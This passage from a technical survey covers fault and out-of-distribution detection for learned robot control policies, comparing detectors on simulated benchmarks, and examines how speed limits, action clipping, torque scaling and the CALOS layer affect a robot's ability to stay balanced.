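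A calibration program can't distinguish an offset from a fault. If somebody left the 10 kg load on the wheeled robot during calibration, the residual would average −0.01 m/s at a force of 60 N, and the program would subtract that average as if it were a modelling error. The monitor would then raise no alarm for the load, but would raise one when somebody removed it. An ankle motor that was weak during calibration would also count as normal, and a stumble during RAPT's calibration would raise the thresholds of every channel it disturbed.

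In the towel experiments with FAIL-Detect, calibrating the band on successful runs from the new setting reduced the false alarms. But many of those runs were slow and jittery, which makes a monitor calibrated on them less likely to flag jitter. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* suggests that some of these runs should perhaps count as failures.

One safeguard is to keep the simulation-based score alongside the recalibrated one. Munn and colleagues learned from the simulation-based score that a wrist controller's gains were set too low, a mistake that range checks did not reveal. The team can also compare each new calibration with earlier ones and with those of other robots of the same model, and inspect the robot if a channel's offset has moved by more than, say, one standard deviation. The team should recalibrate only after an inspection and never automatically after an alarm,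 because automatic recalibration would silence the alarm without removing its cause.

Comparing a calibration with earlier ones will not reveal a fault that was there from the first day. To catch such a fault, the engineer can introduce a known disturbance straight after calibrating, such as strapping on a 10 kg weight or cutting one motor's torque by a fifth, and check that the alarm comes within the permitted delay.

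## What detectors miss and how late they respond

Strapping a weight to a robot tests its monitor against only one disturbance. To learn what a detector tends to miss, researchers have to run many detectors against many disturbances under the same policy. Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench, released in July 2026, for such comparisons. Their first results come from a simulated lunar lander that a learned policy has to set down gently.

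The policy receives eight numbers: the lander's two position coordinates, two velocity components, tilt, rotation rate, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. At every step it fires the left, main or right engine, or none. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 nominal runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine disturbances. A run lasts up to 500 steps and the disturbance begins at step 166, leaving at most 334 steps to detect it.

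### Comparing scores from the same moment

Calculating an AUROC requires nominal scores to compare with the disturbed ones. Taking them from the same run, before the disturbance began, can mislead if the detector's score drifts as a run progresses. Suppose the score climbs steadily from 0 to 5 over 500 steps in every run, disturbed or not. If a disturbance begins at step 166, every score after that step is higher than every score before it, so the AUROC is a perfect 1 even though the disturbance had no effect on the score.

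Matched-time comparison removes this error. The researcher starts a second run from the same random seed without the disturbance and compares the two runs at step 300. In the example, both scores are 3, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

The Lyapunov detector, which estimates how quickly a run diverges from the most similar nominal run, was affected most. Its average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54. Even on runs with no disturbance, it separated the steps after step 166 from the earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.81. The AUROC of PEDM, which compares predicted with actual motion, fell less, from 0.94 to 0.87.

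A team with a real robot can't replay the same moment without the fault. The closest alternative is to compare scores from disturbed runs with scores from nominal runs at the same point in the task or the same phase of the gait.

The table shows each detector's averages over the nine disturbances. The AUROC and the false-positive rate use matched-time comparison. The false-positive rate is the share of undisturbed steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of disturbed steps.

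| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | False-positive rate | Mean delay (of 334 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Gap between predicted and actual motion | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | Averages, slopes and similar statistics over recent steps | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | How rare such data were in nominal runs | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread between several models' predictions | 0.72 | 64% | 132 |
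| Autoencoder | Error after compressing and reconstructing the data | 0.71 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the nominal average, relative to normal spread | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Divergence from similar nominal runs | 0.54 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from a nominal average | 0.50 | 81% | 146 |

### Easy and hard disturbances

Results differ greatly between disturbances, which the averages don't show. For each disturbance, the next table gives the results of the detector with the highest AUROC. Mittag and colleagues edited the first five disturbances into recordings and applied the other four while the policy was flying the lander.

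| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.70 | 85% | 323 |
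| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.92 | 51% | 45 |
| All motion scaled up | PEDM | 0.93 | 17% | 297 |
| Motion scaled up only while the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.64 | 88% | 334 |
| Scaling that grows gradually | PEDM | 0.87 | 49% | 326 |

Broken sensors are easy to detect because they produce readings that never appeared in the nominal runs, but changed physics is harder to detect. Even the best result for any live fault, the 17 percent in the row for scaled motion, would mean more than eight false alarms a second at 50 steps per second.

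The density detector's success with the stuck engine is slightly misleading, because the detector does not check whether the engine responded to its command. It detects the fault only because the fault soon pushes the lander into states that are rare in nominal flight. On a humanoid, the corresponding rare state could be a steep lean, and much of the 0.4 seconds allowed for detection would have passed before the robot reached it.

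Detection depends as much on the size of a disturbance as on its type. PEDM reached its AUROC of 0.93 with motion scaled to 2.2 times normal. Its AUROC fell to 0.83 at 1.6 times normal, 0.71 at 1.3 times, and 0.61 at 1.15 times, where the false-positive rate was 70 percent. A published AUROC therefore means little unless the size of the disturbance is reported with it. The hidden load on the wheeled robot changed its acceleration by a quarter, which is nearer the weak end of this range, though the comparison is loose because the simulator scaled all of the lander's motion, not just its acceleration.

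### Good ranking, late alarms

PEDM had the highest average AUROC, but it raised its alarm an average of 272 steps after the disturbance began, out of a possible 334. At 50 steps per second, that delay would be 5.4 seconds. PEDM raised no alarm before the run ended for the fault tied to the main engine.

The cause is PEDM's alarm threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score in a held-out set of nominal transitions, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. A disturbed score can be well above the nominal score for the same step, which is the only comparison the AUROC measures, and still be below the highest nominal score from any step, which it must exceed to trigger the alarm. A lower threshold would make PEDM's alarms earlier but also produce more false ones, so the delays in the table reflect the thresholds as much as the detectors.

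A short detection delay can be just as misleading. When observations were delayed, the detector based on time-series features was quickest, raising its alarm after 73 steps on average. But its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, so it would probably have raised an alarm about as soon if nothing had been wrong. For the fault tied to the main engine, CUSUM was quickest, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was slightly below chance.

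For plain scaling of motion, by contrast, the time-series detector took 27 steps to respond and had an AUROC of 0.90, while PEDM took 297 steps and had an AUROC of 0.93. An engineer who needed to respond within a second would choose the time-series detector despite its slightly lower AUROC.

These figures all come from one policy and one simulated craft with eight readings, so the detectors may rank differently on a walking robot.

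### A wider comparison and its gaps

After the lander study, the same group compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*). The environments were the lander, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, three walking robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout.

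Their new detector, ACTI, starts from a weakness of prediction errors. A large error can mean that something has changed, or only that this moment is always hard to predict. ACTI therefore uses two models. The forward model $q_f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the reverse model $q_r$ works backwards from the next state to the current one. If a moment is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should largely cancel in the difference:

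$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

ACTI then compares this difference with its normal mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ at the same step of nominal runs, and averages the result over the last 20 steps:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19} z_{t-j}$$

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of disturbed steps, ACTI flagged 13 percent of nominal steps and PEDM flagged 22 percent. ACTI took 11.1 steps on average to raise an alarm and PEDM took 12.5, a difference too small to matter. PEDM no longer looks slow because this time nearly all the detectors set their thresholds by the same rule, the 95th percentile of nominal scores. That rule flags about 5 percent of nominal steps, which is 2.5 false alarms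 a second at 50 steps per second. ACTI takes 1.7 microseconds to score a step, and PEDM takes about 220.

The backward model turned out to be unnecessary. ACTI-Forward, which uses only the forward model with the same calibration and averaging, raised alarms about two steps sooner than the main method and did slightly better on a measure of precision. The two methods' AUROCs did not differ significantly. Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

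Averaging produced most of the measured benefit. At medium severity, going from no averaging to a 20-step window raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but also lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Giving the models the action as an input raised the AUROC by only 0.010 and brought the alarm forward by about six steps. In an early trial with one policy and no matched-time comparison, the action input had appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09.

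Comparing each score with the normal value for that step added another 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps. This works when every run starts the same way and follows the same schedule. A robot that walks around a warehouse all day has no meaningful step number, so its engineers would have to use gait phase or task stage instead.

The high average needs a large caveat because of the disturbances behind it. Before running any detector, Mittag and colleagues checked whether each of the nine disturbances behaved sensibly in each environment, for instance whether a higher severity setting had a larger effect. Of the 54 combinations, 39 passed. Only four disturbances passed in all six environments, and the main ranking uses only those: noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. The first three are the kind of edits to recordings that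 the lander study had already found easy to detect, and only the stuck actuator acted on the live system.

None of the faults that change the dynamics passed on any of the three walking bodies, mostly because they made the simulation numerically unstable. So the 0.958 is weak evidence about a legged robot carrying a new payload or walking on a slippery floor.

When such faults did qualify, the scores were lower and more variable. On the lander, ACTI averaged 0.81 over five severities when all motion was scaled and 0.72 when the scaling grew gradually. Scores for delayed observations were about 0.68 in both environments where that fault qualified. For a change tied to one action, ACTI scored 0.89 in Breakout, far above PEDM's 0.60, but no detector scored above 0.65 on Acrobot.

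### Slow drift

A fault that grows slowly is almost undetectable at first. Suppose wear in a joint shifts the residual by another 0.01 standard deviations at every step, at 50 steps per second. With a threshold that allows one false alarm every eight hours, a test that checks each step separately takes more than 5 seconds to raise an alarm, and by then the residual has shifted by 2.7 standard deviations. Either of the cumulative sums from the threshold calculations takes roughly 2 seconds at the same false-alarm rate.

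Surprisingly, CUSUM came last in the lander study and was not the best detector even for gradual drift. In the follow-up study, which describes the method in more detail, CUSUM summed the deviations of the state variables from their nominal averages. A lander's height differs from its average for most of any descent, so the sum grows in nominal runs too, which probably explains the poor results. These results are evidence against applying CUSUM to raw states, but they do not test it on dynamics residuals, which average zero as long as the model is right.

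A threshold based on recent scores, like the one in Pan and colleagues' visual monitor, rises as a slow fault raises those scores, so at least one threshold should stay fixed between calibrations.

### A policy that never provokes the change

Some faults show only during particular actions. A worn brake has no effect until the robot brakes, just as the hidden load had no effect on the residual while the robot was parked. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem that, because the policy determines which data the robot collects, the robot may never explore the part of the world that has changed.

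The fault tied to the lander's main engine is a case of this, and it also shows how scoring can exaggerate the problem. Every step after the onset counts as disturbed, including those in which the main engine is off and the fault does nothing. Let $p$ be the share of steps in which the fault is active. A detector with no memory that catches all of those steps, and scores the rest like nominal ones, has an AUROC of

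$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{2}.$$

If the engine fires in 27 percent of steps, this perfect detector scores 0.64, the same as PEDM. Part of PEDM's poor result may therefore come from the labels. Averaging over recent steps avoids this limit because evidence from active steps carries over to inactive ones. This may be one reason ACTI did so much better than PEDM in Breakout.

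A passive monitor may also confuse a new fault with a familiar difficulty. In an example from Sontakke and colleagues, a robot that has learned to lift blocks of many weights fails to lift one. The block may be heavy, as some were in training, or it may be light and seem heavy because of a broken actuator, which training did not cover.

GalilAI separates the two by experiment. The robot first collects the training environments most like the current one, here those with heavy blocks. It then searches for a sequence of actions whose results would split these environments and the current one into two clusters. If the current environment ends up alone in its cluster, the robot behaves differently than it would with any heavy block, and GalilAI reports the environment as new.

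Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI on a simulated three-fingered robot and three simulated walkers, with ten random seeds per setting. It detected every change in the rate at which the robot's sensors reported, but was weak on small changes of other kinds. On two of the walkers, it often missed a body mass of 0.8 or 1.2 times normal, and it had trouble detecting small changes in gravity.

The search produced ingenious experiments, but most were unsuitable for real hardware. It measured gravity by letting the robot fall, and tested the robot's mass without interference from friction by having it do headstands. The search also takes repeated attempts in the changed environment, which is impractical for a robot in service. An engineer can instead design one or two safe test movements in advance, such as a gentle acceleration that reveals a hidden load, or a slow shift of weight from foot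 to foot before a walk.

### Feedback that hides the fault

A good controller corrects the effects of a fault, so the robot's position stays close to the target while its safety margin shrinks. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tests fault-detection programs on a laboratory helicopter, notes that faults are harder to detect when a feedback controller is running.

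van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, measured how complete this concealment can be. They simulated a cart that balances a pole, under a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the cart, and multiplied the torque that tips the pole over by a factor $d$. Each setting had 100 runs.

| Factor $d$ | Runs in which the pole fell | Mean tilt error (rad) | Autocorrelation of the motor force |
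|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.0029 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 (normal) | 0% | 0.0024 | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0.0028 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0.0103 | 0.83 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.544 | – |

The tilt error was no larger with twice the normal tipping torque than with half the normal torque. A monitor that checked only the pole's angle would not have detected a problem until the system was close to collapse.

The last column gives the signal that van Beers and colleagues propose instead. A system near the edge of stability takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so each value of the motor force resembles the one before it more closely. The lag-1 autocorrelation measures this resemblance and approaches 1 as the system nears instability. Calculating it requires no model and no recordings of failures. Van Beers and colleagues report the same trend in real flights of a quadrotor whose propellers they damaged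 step by step.

However, the autocorrelation rose only from 0.74 to 0.79. Van Beers and colleagues calculated it over windows of 32 samples, or about a third of a second. By a standard rough formula, one such estimate has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-0.74^2)/32} \approx 0.12$, more than twice the rise. It would take about 16 seconds of data for the rise to equal three standard errors. The method therefore suits gradual wear, and van Beers and colleagues say it gives no warning of a sudden, catastrophic fault.

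A cheaper precaution, as for a stiff arm with an extra load, is to record motor currents as well as positions.

### A normal range that is too broad

A detector can also miss a fault because it has learned to accept too wide a range of motion. Suppose a wheeled robot in a given state drives forwards half the time and backwards half the time, so its speed changes by +0.04 or −0.04 m/s in one step. A model that takes only the state as input must cover both outcomes, and if it fits a single bell curve, it predicts an average change of zero with a standard deviation of 0.04 m/s. If a weak motor produces a change of only +0.03 m/s, that is within the expected range. For a forward command, a model that also takes the command as input predicts +0.04 m/s with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.005 m/s, so the same motion is 2 standard deviations from the prediction.

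Mittag and colleagues give this as the reason action inputs help. They say the gain was only 0.010 because their policies nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the state already indicates the action. They expect a larger gain for policies that act more randomly, but have not tested this.

Other detectors can also miss disturbances. A flexible autoencoder can learn to reconstruct disturbed data as accurately as nominal data. If a threshold is set above the highest score in the calibration recording, the detector misses any disturbance that scores no higher than that maximum. RAPT, which uses such thresholds, missed 6 of 24 disturbed runs on a real humanoid.

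More nominal data does not always improve detection. If engineers train one model on recordings from smooth floors, carpets and ramps without giving it the surface as an input, its normal range has to cover all three, and a robot slipping on the smooth floor may look like one walking normally on a ramp. Separate models or thresholds for each surface keep the range narrow, provided the robot can reliably identify the surface it is on.

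### Delayed but plausible readings

In the lander study, delayed observations were true readings from up to ten steps earlier, so a detector that checks each reading separately cannot detect the delay.

PEDM has slightly more information for detecting a delay, because it pairs each change of state with a command. Under a delay of $k$ steps, the change that the monitor receives at time $t$ resulted from the action $a_{t-k}$, but the monitor compares it with a prediction based on $a_t$. The change and the prediction disagree only if the policy has changed its action in the meantime. While the lander fires the same engine for a long time, the delayed data still fit the model. This probably accounts for much of PEDM's modest AUROC of 0.70 and for its late alarm, which came on average 11 steps before the end of the run.

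On a real robot, the policy would also act on the stale readings and might begin to oscillate, which would make the fault easier to detect but much more dangerous. If each sensor stamps its readings with the time of measurement, a simple program can compare the stamp with the controller's clock and raise an alarm after a few milliseconds, without waiting for oscillation. The sensor has to add the stamp, because a stamp added on arrival leaves out any delay in transit.

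### Errors that persist from step to step

Most tests of detectors add noise that is independent at every step. A smudge on a camera lens produces a different pattern, with errors that stay similar from one image to the next. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built tests around such errors. They generated noise in which each value depends on an earlier one,

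$$Y_t = 0.95\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

or on the value two steps back. The size of the noise stayed the same throughout a run. Before the disturbance it was independent from step to step, and afterwards it was correlated.

PEDM did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.51 on pure noise, 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the state itself. This is because PEDM scores one step at a time, and no single error is larger than before.

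The change does show over several steps. The average of ten readings has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single reading when the noise is independent, because the errors partly cancel, but 0.92 times when successive readings have a correlation of 0.95, because the errors hardly cancel. A detector that averages ten readings therefore has a signal nearly three times its normal size.

Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, calculates 794 statistics for each state variable over a window of the last ten steps, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. It then uses an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees, to measure how easily these statistics can be separated from those of nominal examples, and averages the scores over the variables. DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 30 of the 32 tests with correlated noise.

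They also added a cumulative sum to both detectors and aimed for one false alarm in a hundred undisturbed runs. When correlated noise affected the observations of a cart balancing a pole, DEXTER raised its alarm after 13 to 23 steps on average and PEDM after 79 to 199. DEXTER was much less successful when the noise altered the state of a simulated arm, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.70.

But PEDM detects large, abrupt changes in the physics sooner than DEXTER. When a strong outside force acted on the cart, PEDM raised an alarm after about one step, while DEXTER raised none before the run ended. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both kinds of detector. If each raises a false alarm in 1 percent of nominal runs, the pair will raise one in at most 2 percent, a modest increase given that each can catch disturbances the other misses or detects late.

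DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics, which can make it too slow to run on a robot. In the fifteen-detector comparison, it took between 4 and 117 milliseconds to score one step, depending on the environment, and a robot that runs at 50 steps per second has only 20 milliseconds per step. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cuts the 794 statistics to two. One is the average over the window, which reveals a shift in the signal's level. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones in the window, which reveals a change in the signal's shape.

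Over 24 tests with correlated noise, DEEDEE's AUROC averaged 0.82 and DEXTER's 0.75. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, but it needs some tuning, for which Aljaafari and colleagues used 100 extra runs. It also shares DEXTER's weakness. On the simulated arm, PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99 for four of the five severe changes to the physics or the commands, while DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72.

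Nasvytis and colleagues warn that a monitor unable to detect such patterns leaves a robot open to deliberate manipulation of its signals as well as to accidental faults.

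## Making the policy itself more cautious

After an alarm, a robot can hand control to another controller or compensate for the disturbance. A simpler response is to leave the policy in control and limit it. In the formulas below, $c$ is the task command, such as a walking speed, $a_t$ is the policy's action at step $t$, and a prime marks the limited value. Clip replaces a number outside the given bounds with the nearest bound.

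| Limit | Formula | What it preserves | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower commanded speed | $c' = \operatorname{clip}(c, -c_{\max}, c_{\max})$ | The full range of actions for balance | Speed, and torque while the robot brakes |
| Clipped actions | $a'_t = \operatorname{clip}(a_t, -a_{\max}, a_{\max})$ | Every small action, unchanged | Large corrections |
| Rate limit | $a'_t = a'_{t-1} + \operatorname{clip}(a_t - a'_{t-1}, -r, r)$ | The full size of any action that lasts long enough | Fast corrections |
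| Scaling by anomaly score | $a'_t = \alpha(s_t)\,a_t$, with $\alpha$ falling as the score $s_t$ rises | The proportions between joints | The strength of every correction |
| Risk-averse policy | $a'_t \sim \pi_{\text{cautious}}(\cdot \mid o_t)$ | The full range of actions, used as in training | Speed, and sometimes the task |

### Limiting the task or the balance

A walking policy's actions both carry out the speed command and keep the robot upright. Lowering the speed command makes the task easier and leaves all the torque available for balance. Limiting the actions reduces the torque available for balance as well as for following the command, often when the robot needs it most to stay upright.

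Take a 35 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.8 m up, and treat it as an inverted pendulum with 60 N·m of corrective torque at its base. For small tilts, the largest tilt it can hold while standing still is

$$\theta_{\max} = \frac{\tau}{mgh} = \frac{60}{35 \times 9.81 \times 0.8} \approx 0.218 \text{ rad} \approx 12.5^\circ.$$

With half the torque, the robot can hold a lean of only about 6.3 degrees. If it is already moving, it can recover only while $\theta + \dot\theta\,T$ stays below $\theta_{\max}$, where $T$ is the pendulum's time constant of 0.29 seconds. Starting upright, it can recover from a shove of up to 0.61 m/s with full torque but only 0.31 m/s with half, so halving the torque would make it fall after a 0.5 m/s shove.

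Foot length can also limit how far the robot can lean. Holding a lean of 12.5 degrees requires a foot that reaches 17.5 cm in front of the ankle. With one that reaches only 10 cm, the robot tips at about 34 N·m, or 7.2 degrees, so halving the motor torque to 30 N·m would reduce its maximum lean by less than one degree. Engineers should work out which limit the robot reaches first before they cap its torque.

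A lower speed can free torque for balance. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8 m tall humanoid to sprint. At top speed, its hip and knee joints ran at about 99 percent of their torque limits. In simulation at 6.5 m/s, the robot recovered from 56 percent of backward pushes and 72 percent of sideways ones. At 5.5 m/s, 15 percent slower, it recovered from all of them, as it did at 1.0 m/s.

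Some robots already have a speed limit that a monitor could use. The humanoid in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) walks forward at up to 1.0 m/s unless an operator switches on a fast mode, which raises the limit to 3.0 m/s. A monitor could cancel the fast mode when it raises an alarm.

The speed command should fall gradually, because braking also uses torque. In the pendulum model, an upright robot that slows by 2 m/s every second needs $mha = 35 \times 0.8 \times 2 = 56$ N·m, almost all of its 60 N·m. A walking robot can reduce this by leaning back or taking a longer step, but a sudden drop in the command still leaves it little torque to resist a push.

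A command of zero may not make the robot stand still either. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree H1 humanoid running a walking policy kept stepping and drifted when given a zero command. The team should test the lowest permitted speed as carefully as the highest.

*When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (Li, 2026) tested in simulation whether to train a second network to choose the best command in each situation for walking policies whose weights stayed fixed. On a quadruped, even choosing the best of three speed factors for each run with hindsight saved only 1.0 percent more mechanical work than using one well-chosen factor throughout. None of Li's main tests justified deploying a learned adapter, although some were inconclusive. Li measured energy use rather than falls, so the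 result doesn't settle the question for safety, but a fixed lower speed is a sensible starting point.

### Clipping and smoothing the actions

When a policy outputs joint angles, the inner controller computes the torque with a formula that Muraccioli and colleagues set out:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_0 + a - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q_0$ is a reference posture, $q$ is the measured joint angle, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. Clipping the action limits the target angle exactly but limits the torque only indirectly. If $K_p$ is 100 N·m per radian, an action of 0.6 rad produces 60 N·m at a joint that is at rest in the reference posture, and clipping the action to 0.3 rad halves the torque. But if the joint is at rest 0.2 rad from the reference posture in the opposite direction, the clipped action still produces 50 N·m.

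Clipping actions has much the same effect on a policy as weakening the robot's motors. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses clipping as one of its simulated faults. It cuts a quadruped's action range from ±1.0 to ±0.3, which caps the torque at 30 percent of the physical limit whatever the network outputs. A monitor that clips actions in response to a disturbance therefore adds a second disturbance, which the policy's training may not have included.

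A policy that succeeds in every test at one torque limit can fail often when the limit is slightly lower. *HiFAR* (2025) trained a humanoid 118 cm tall to get up after a fall and lowered its torque limits in simulation. At 85 percent of normal torque, the robot got up in every attempt. At 75 percent, it still got up every time from its front but only 6 times in 10 from its back.

Torque limits may also fail to prevent harm. Muraccioli and colleagues gave a simulated H1 an aggressive speed command in 200 trials. The robot exceeded its joint limits in 84 percent of them and collided with itself in the other 16 percent. Capping the torques at the motors' limits made no difference, because a joint can move too far without exceeding its torque limit.

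Some robots benefit from torque limits. The four-legged robot in *SATA* (2025) passes its policy's torques through a biomechanical model that limits excessive values and damps oscillations. The paper describes this as crucial to the robot's safety when somebody sweeps its legs from under it. A robot standing on four feet also has a wider base than a biped, so it can probably give up more torque before it falls.

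Rate limits allow large torques but delay them. If the limit is 10 N·m per step, a joint whose torque has to change from −60 to +60 N·m needs 12 steps, or 0.24 seconds at 50 steps per second. An uncorrected tilt that starts from rest grows by more than a third in that time.

A low-pass filter smooths actions by blending each one with the previous output:

$$a'_t = \beta\,a'_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,a_t$$

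*Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) applies this filter to a policy that balances a skid-steer loader, a small construction vehicle. The policy could run without the filter but behaved better with it. The policy had already learned to use small, smooth actions, so the filter probably had little to remove.

For slowly changing actions, the filter lags by $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps. At 50 steps per second, $\beta = 0.5$ adds 20 milliseconds and $\beta = 0.8$ adds 80. Whether a robot can tolerate this lag depends on its gait, so a filter that steadies one policy may make another fall. *LoComposition* (2026) added a 20-millisecond action delay to two simulated quadruped policies that had trained without it. One policy always kept a foot on the ground, and its average velocity error rose from 0.19 to 0.26. The other had all four feet in the air about a quarter of the time, and its error rose from 0.17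 to 0.47. In one run of the second policy on rough ground, the robot tipped over after about five seconds.

### Scaling actions by the anomaly score

A scale factor can tighten the limit gradually as the anomaly score rises, without waiting for an alarm:

$$\alpha(s) = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{high}} - s}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}},\; \alpha_{\min},\; 1\right)$$

With $s_{\text{low}} = 2$ and $s_{\text{high}} = 6$, a score of 2 leaves the actions unchanged and a score of 4 halves them. The minimum $\alpha_{\min}$ keeps the scaling factor above zero.

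If the factor multiplies the balancing torque, it can cause the fall it is meant to prevent. Suppose the 35 kg robot tilts by 8 degrees, and 60 N·m of torque is enough to hold it there. If the unusual tilt raises the score and lowers the factor to 0.6, the robot has only 36 N·m and can hold a tilt of at most 7.5 degrees. It tilts further, so the score rises and the factor falls again.

If a policy outputs joint angles, scaling its actions also moves the target towards the reference posture, which may be far from the robot's current posture. For example, if a crouching robot holds its knee with an action of 0.8 rad, a factor of 0.5 moves the target by 0.4 rad. With the same gain of 100 N·m per radian, the knee torque changes by 40 N·m in a single step, so a response meant to be cautious jolts the robot.

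*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in a robot arm. To make the arm gentler on real hardware, its developers reduced the scale of the policy's actions, halving it in some directions. They did this gradually during further training because an immediate change would have destabilised the policy. A runtime limiter makes such a change immediately, without retraining.

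Even an arm that can't fall may do worse when it moves more slowly. In *FreeSpeed*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026) slowed policies that had learned four real manipulation tasks from demonstrations. At normal speed, the policies succeeded in 93.8 percent of attempts. When the researchers shrank every movement by the same factor, success fell to 82.5 percent at half the normal commanded speed, 66.2 percent at 0.3 times and 55.0 percent at 0.2 times. They attribute the decline to slower movement producing observations unlike the demonstrations, which moves the policy further out of distribution.

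Their remedy is to slow the arm less when its planned path bends sharply, because sharp bends tend to occur during grasping and placing. The scale factor is

$$f = f_c + (f_s - f_c)\,e^{-\lambda I},$$

where $I$ is the largest change of direction in the plan, $f_s$ is the full slowdown, $f_c$ is a milder one, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the factor moves between them. With this rule, the policies succeeded in 90.0 percent of attempts at a command of 0.2. They actually moved at 0.40 times normal speed, so part of the gain might seem to come from slowing less. But uniform scaling at a command of 0.3 produced a similar real speed, 0.37 times normal, and succeeded in only 66.2 percent. Where the arm slowed therefore mattered a great deal.

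The factor in this method depends on the shape of the plan, not on an anomaly score. Still, the method suggests that a monitor should not slow a robot most during the delicate part of a task just because anomaly scores are high there. For policies that plan many actions at once, a monitor can also shorten the sequence the robot commits to, as Pan and colleagues' visual monitor does, without changing the size of each action.

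### CALOS: scaling torque against redirecting it

The clearest demonstration of the danger of scaling comes from a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. In September 2026, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, compared several layers that adjust a learned policy's torque $\tau_0$ to keep the drone from tilting too far. One of these layers measures how far the drone is from a calm, correct attitude:

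$$V = \tfrac12 q_g \lVert e_g \rVert^2 + \tfrac12 q_\omega \lVert \Omega \rVert^2$$

Here $e_g$ is the tilt error, $\Omega$ is the rotation rate, and $q_g$ and $q_\omega$ are weights. The layer multiplies the torque by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1 to make $V$ shrink at a rate of at least $cV$, where $c$ is a positive constant. When the error is large, this requirement becomes so strict that $s$ falls towards zero, and the drone loses the torque it needs to recover.

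CALOS instead looks for the smallest change to the torque that satisfies the same requirement and the tilt limits:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \tfrac12\lVert \tau - \tau_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A\tau \le b$$

The matrix $A$ and vector $b$ express the limits for the current state. If the policy commands a torque of (3, 4) about two axes and the limit forbids any positive torque about the first, scaling can satisfy the limit only by reducing both values to zero. The optimisation gives (0, 4), which keeps the torque about the second axis.

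The table gives the average sideways tracking error in metres. On the two unseen paths, the drone also started far from its target.

| Layer | Training path | Harder unseen path | Unseen circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.165 |
| Torque scaling | 0.127 | 0.256 | 0.569 |
| Redirected torque, tilt limits only | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.040 |
| CALOS, exact optimisation | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.042 |

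On the training path, the error was smaller with scaling than with no layer. The failure appeared only when the drone had a large error to correct. A team that tested such a limiter only in normal operation would probably have approved it.

These results come entirely from simulation, and the drone's state, rather than an alarm for out-of-distribution conditions, triggers the layer. Each policy also trained with its own layer switched on. When Cesareo and colleagues turned CALOS off after training, the error on the circle was 0.041 m, almost the same as with the layer on, so CALOS's advantage over the unprotected policy came from training, not from correcting torques at runtime. They did not publish the same test for scaling, so it is unclear how much of its 0.569 m error came from the limiter and how much from a worse policy.

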